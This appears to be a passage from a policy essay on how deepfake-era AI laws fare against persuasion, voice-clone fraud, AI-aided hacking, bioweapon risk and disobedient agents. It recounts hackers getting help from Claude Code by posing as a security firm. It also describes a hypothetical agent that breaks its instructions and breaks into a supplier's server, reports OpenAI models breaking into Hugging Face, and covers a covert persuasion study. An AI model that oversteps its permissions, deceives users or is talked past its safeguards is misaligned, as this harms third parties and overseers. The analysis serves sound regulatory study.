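| Persuasion in conversation | Many replies to one person | No | Often not | Notice that the speaker is an AI |
| Voice and identity fraud | A fake call or message | No, it goes to one target | Yes | Hidden mark in generated audio |
| AI-aided hacking | Commands and code | No | Sometimes | Verified accounts and logs |
| Help with biological weapons | Instructions, then laboratory work | No | No | Tests of a model's answers before launch |
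| Agents that act against instructions | The system's own actions | No | Sometimes the operator | Logs, and orders to restrict a service |

None of the five depends on publication, so a duty that begins when somebody posts a file does little about any of them.

### Persuasion without a fake

AI systems now persuade people better than skilled humans do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had models and people argue for positions on British policy in live text chats, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models'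 advantage over the best-coached debaters disappeared.

The effect extends beyond opinions to actions. In the same research, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects in conversations that urged people to sign real British petitions.

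The closest inherited tool is a notice that the speaker is a machine. California passed a law in 2018 against using an undisclosed bot to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which contains the deepfake duty, also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. Such notices work against a bot that pretends to be human, but do little when people already know they are talking to a chatbot. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling an argument as written by AI barely made it less persuasive.

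The owner of a popular chatbot could also secretly instruct it to push one side of an issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 American voters. They built an assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then secretly told one group's assistant to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

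Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects were equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The main obstacle was that there were few opportunities to persuade, since after five weeks only a third of the target group had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw a mention. If the hidden instruction had no effect on those people, its effect on the rest was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057, which is still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

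This is good but incomplete evidence against the more dramatic fears about covert persuasion. The researchers chose a subject that comes up easily in talk about jobs and money, so a company would probably find it harder to bring up abortion or immigration covertly. But a real effect of one point across a whole electorate could decide a close vote. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company needs open persuasion to achieve much, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate.

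The participants knew they were using an AI but not that it had been given a political instruction, which neither a label nor a watermark would have revealed. A rule for this case would need to require companies to disclose political instructions to their models or let auditors look for them, and neither requirement comes from deepfake law.

### Hacking and biological weapons

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers had told the model that they were a security firm testing defences. Models have since become much better at such work.

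The verified accounts and stored logs required by China's early rules on synthetic media help investigators find a person who misuses a service. A provider that monitors use can also stop an attack in progress, as Anthropic did when it closed the hackers' accounts. But if a hacker downloads a model and runs it privately, the provider has no logs. Marking the output does almost nothing to help, because text watermarks are weak in code and the victim sees network traffic rather than the model's output. China's filing tests examine a model's answers and do not measure whether it can break into computer systems.

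Biological weapons are even less like deepfakes. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, describe a "risk chain" in which a person with a harmful intention forms a biological idea, turns it into data such as a pathogen's genome, makes a live organism from the data, cultures and tests it, and releases it. The public sees nothing until people fall ill. A penalty after release would not undo the harm and might not deter anyone from causing it.

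It is uncertain how much AI helps along this chain. In April 2025 the Virology Capabilities Test reported that OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of difficult laboratory questions correctly, against 22.1% for expert virologists working in their own specialities. The next month Anthropic began adding protections to its strongest models because it could no longer rule out that they would help somebody with basic training make such a weapon. These are reasons for precaution, but they do not show that a novice could complete the laboratory stages, which also require materials, equipment and practical skill.

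Wang and Barocas therefore recommend regulating the whole chain. Governments can require suppliers to screen orders for biological materials, license researchers who handle dangerous agents, and enforce laboratory security. They should also ask which of these barriers AI could weaken. A model might combine several stages into one, find a route that uses uncontrolled materials, or cut the time and cost of each step. A physical barrier may still stop a better-informed novice, but secrecy about methods protects much less once a model can explain them.

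Among the inherited tools, testing before launch comes closest to fitting the risks of more capable systems, since it at least happens early enough. Developers can also make their models refuse dangerous questions, much as image companies filter requests for sexual fakes of real people. The frontier statutes go further and require some developers to assess these dangers, but, as shown earlier, they came from a different line of policy.

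### A cloned voice and an intruding agent

Payment fraud is the case the 2019 legislators would recognise most easily. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives totals of 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. Those losses are roughly 4% of the $20.877 billion that SecureWorld (2026) reports for all internet crime. The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is plausible, since a victim may never learn that software produced the voice on the phone.

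On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over an alleged $129 million fraud. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that the group is accused of imitating the voices or images of executives and of lawyers at major firms. The men are presumed innocent, and extradition requests are pending.

*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) uses the indictment to describe one attempted fraud. In October 2024 an employee of a New York investment bank received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive. The message, sent through an e-signature platform, included a confidentiality agreement to sign and the name of an outside lawyer to phone. If the employee asked whether any colleagues had signed, the fake lawyer's script was to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody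 else had signed yet. The employee authorised a payment. According to Brinsa, the group sought about $2.85 million, and the bank's back office stopped the transfer.

In the first stage of such a scheme, a company whose software clones the voice may have to put a hidden mark in the audio, as the EU and California require of the services they cover. But a criminal can use a tool that ignores the rule, a phone line carries no metadata, and the employee has no detector running during the call. The email and the agreement need no synthetic media. Laws on sexual images do not apply, and neither do election laws, because the executive is not a candidate. The last effective barrier is a second person who can hold the money.

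Afterwards prosecutors charged wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, which cover a forged voice as well as a forged letter, so they needed no deepfake statute. Their difficulties are practical, such as finding suspects abroad and recovering money. Fideuram, part of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, lost about €95 million in February 2026 through a fake WhatsApp message from Intesa's chief executive and the cloned voice of a well-known lawyer. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) puts the amount still missing at €36 million. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the chairman himself believed the request and ordered the transfers. A rule requiring a senior person to approve payments would therefore not have helped.

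Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to finish a sales report by morning, using only the retailer's own computers. Some figures are missing. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old file, logs in to the supplier's server, copies the customer database, extracts the figures and completes the report. Nobody asked it to break in, and its instructions forbade it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which shows that the danger is real.

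All four assumptions fail here. The report is accurate, and a watermark in it would correctly identify it as AI-written but give no hint of the theft. Nobody published the database, so a law triggered by publication might never apply. The supplier's server accepted a valid password, so no person had to believe anything false.

China's inherited tools would do slightly better than the American ones. Officials could reconstruct events from the provider's logs and use the 2022 deep synthesis provisions to halt the service's updates or new registrations. That power would help only if the provisions covered the product and the authorities learned of the break-in. Testing the model's answers before launch would probably not have revealed the risk, because the agent could respond properly to every question about hacking and still misuse a password halfway through a long task. Models are also becoming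 harder to oversee, since they increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning.

General law, which handled the cloned voice well, is also weaker here. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. The retailer did not intend to do so, and prosecutors cannot charge the agent because it is not a person. The supplier could sue for negligence, but would have to show what the retailer or the developer should have done differently. Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial loss.

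Controls on the action itself would help: expiring passwords, permissions that confine the agent to certain machines, a monitor that can stop it, and a duty to report the intrusion. Computer security specialists have used most of these for decades, but the legislators who wrote the deepfake laws had no reason to consider them.

### Diverted effort or useful practice?

Critics can argue that lawmakers drew the wrong lesson from deepfakes. On this view, disclosure looks like the natural remedy for a misleading video, so officials spend years on icons, metadata and type sizes while models become capable of far more dangerous things. By January 2026, 28 American states had laws on election deepfakes, but only California, New York and Illinois seem to have enacted general laws on frontier AI by the end of that year.

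In August 2026, Mike Masnick argued on Techdirt that the EU's marking duty grew out of a largely overhyped fear of deepfakes, and that its burden will fall on people who use AI properly. He expects hostile readers to treat a watermark as proof of cheating, even if a writer used AI only for editing. That concern is reasonable, but his claim that deepfakes "aren't really much of a problem" is too broad, given the losses from voice fraud and the number of women depicted in sexual deepfakes. The claim is more convincing for election videos, where nobody has yet documented harm on the scale that legislators feared in 2019. Masnick's argument supports the view that effort went to the wrong place, but not the view that it should have gone to stricter rules on capabilities, which he does not ask for.

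Proving that deepfake rules diverted effort from the risks of more capable systems would require evidence of a trade-off, such as staff moved from testing models to working on labels, a bill on capabilities that lost its place to a deepfake bill, or a drafter's statement that the committee had time for only one. Very little such evidence exists. The number of state deepfake laws is not such evidence, because a legislature that passed none would not necessarily have regulated pathogens instead. In Washington, fake voices and videos helped win attention for AI in general, including the risks that the 2023 executive order covered.

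The evidence from China is somewhat better, because its standards committee warned of weapons and loss of control in 2024 and then left both out of its binding tests. But a shortage of reliable tests could also explain the omission.

The opposing view is that early rules gave governments practice. Officials learned to define synthetic media, companies built compliance teams, and engineers produced formats for signed records. A state that has these can adapt them faster than another state can build them from nothing. In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) similarly argues that regulators can avoid repeating mistakes by reusing access for outside researchers, independent audits and legal protection for people who test systems in good faith.

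Appel also notes that the transfer is limited because social media companies mostly moderate content after somebody posts it, while an AI company can shape or refuse an answer before the user sees it. Users may not notice when it does. A complaints form for removing posts is therefore of little use against a dangerous answer in a private chat, but an auditor's right to inspect a company's systems could help in both settings.

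Some technical ideas might also transfer. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems, so that a website's operator could tell which system an agent was and who was responsible for it. Such an identifier resembles a provenance record, but for actions instead of pictures. It would help with agents used honestly, such as those that book flights or negotiate prices. But just as a forger strips the metadata from a video, an agent that logs in with somebody else's password would be unlikely to carry an identifier.

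Experience regulating synthetic media seems to help governments mainly with other consumer services, where officials can again look at what users see and how many users there are. China's regulator, for example, adapted its existing assessments and filings to emotional dependence on AI companions within months. The same experience has not put China ahead on hacking, weapons and disobedient agents. It had the most developed system for synthetic media but still has no binding test for these capabilities, while the EU and California imposed duties on frontier developers without a deepfake regulator to build on. These three jurisdictions differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot settle whether early rules built general capacity.

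Better evidence would come from inside agencies. Researchers could check whether staff who worked on synthetic media now evaluate AI agents, whether the same software and reporting channels are used for both, and whether new rules took less time as a result. Hardly anyone outside these agencies can now measure this, especially in China.

### Uses, techniques and the future-proof law

Many legal scholars would avoid the dispute by regulating how people use a technology and the effects of that use. Wang and Barocas give three reasons: a rule about a technique goes out of date, it covers harmless systems while missing harmful ones, and companies can redesign their products to escape it. As an example of such a redesign, they cite Aereo, which gave each customer a separate tiny antenna and a separate copy of every television programme so that its service would fall outside copyright law as courts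 had interpreted it. The US Supreme Court held in 2014 that Aereo was doing essentially what a cable company does and had infringed copyright.

They would allow rules on the technique itself only when three conditions hold:

- a rule on uses and effects clearly cannot deal with the risk;
- the harm is severe and plausible, and results from the technology itself;
- the benefits of the rule exceed its costs.

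Voice fraud fails the first condition for special rules, because fraud law already covers it. The case is better for filters against sexual deepfakes, since software produces the harm immediately and cheaply, and takedowns come too late for the victim. The case is strongest for biological weapons, if models make them easier to build, because courts cannot undo the harm of a pandemic.

The intruding agent is a problem for the whole approach of regulating uses, which depends on harm following from a use that somebody chose. The retailer chose a harmless use, writing a sales report, and the danger came from what the system could do and how well anyone controlled it. Regulators could still write the rule in terms of effects, for example by making whoever runs an agent responsible for unauthorised access. But a rule that prevents the break-in has to cover the system itself, including its permissions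 and monitoring.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes trying to "future-proof" the law with new statutes. He places deepfakes in a long series of scares, including those over the printing press, comic books and elevators. He argues that legislators cannot know enough about a changing technology to write good special rules, that large companies influence the rules they do write, and that bad rules are hard to repeal. In his view, fraud, negligence, defamation and consumer protection law are general enough to apply to new facts case by case.

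The New York indictment fits his argument almost perfectly. The history of sexual deepfakes fits it less well, because existing laws on intimate images probably did not cover composites until legislatures changed them. Even then, Virginia needed only one sentence to change its law, which supports his preference for modest, general changes.

Dickinson accepts that AI can make fault hard to prove and offers several existing ways around the problem. Courts could presume carelessness in the kinds of accident that rarely happen without it. They could hold makers liable without proof of fault, although he discusses this for physical injuries and the supplier in the example suffered none. Or they could adopt a standard proposed by Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and AI systems that do the same task. This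 test is attractive for driving, where accident figures exist, but nobody yet knows the average for an agent with access to a company's network.

The deeper difficulty is that judges develop general law by deciding cases, which begin only after someone has been injured. This is a sensible way to learn about misleading websites, where each mistake is small and the defendant can usually pay, but a poor way to learn about engineered pathogens, where the first case could arise from a disaster that no company could pay for.

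Attempts to future-proof laws have had mixed results. In 2021 the European Commission said it had made its definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", but negotiators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before the AI Act became law. China's broad definition of deep synthesis, by contrast, already included chatbots when ChatGPT appeared. Although it names a technique, a 1991 American statute was also worded broadly enough to cover later technology. It restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that this includes voices made with AI.

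These examples are too few to prove that either approach works better, and anyone can pick the ones that suit their side. A fair test would follow a large set of technology laws for about 20 years, recording how often legislators amended each one, how often harmful conduct escaped it and how much harmless activity it restricted, but most AI laws are less than three years old. Wang and Barocas suggest the more modest precaution of writing a review schedule into any technical rule from the start. This does not require predicting what the next models will do, but it helps only if the reviewers can change the rule quickly.
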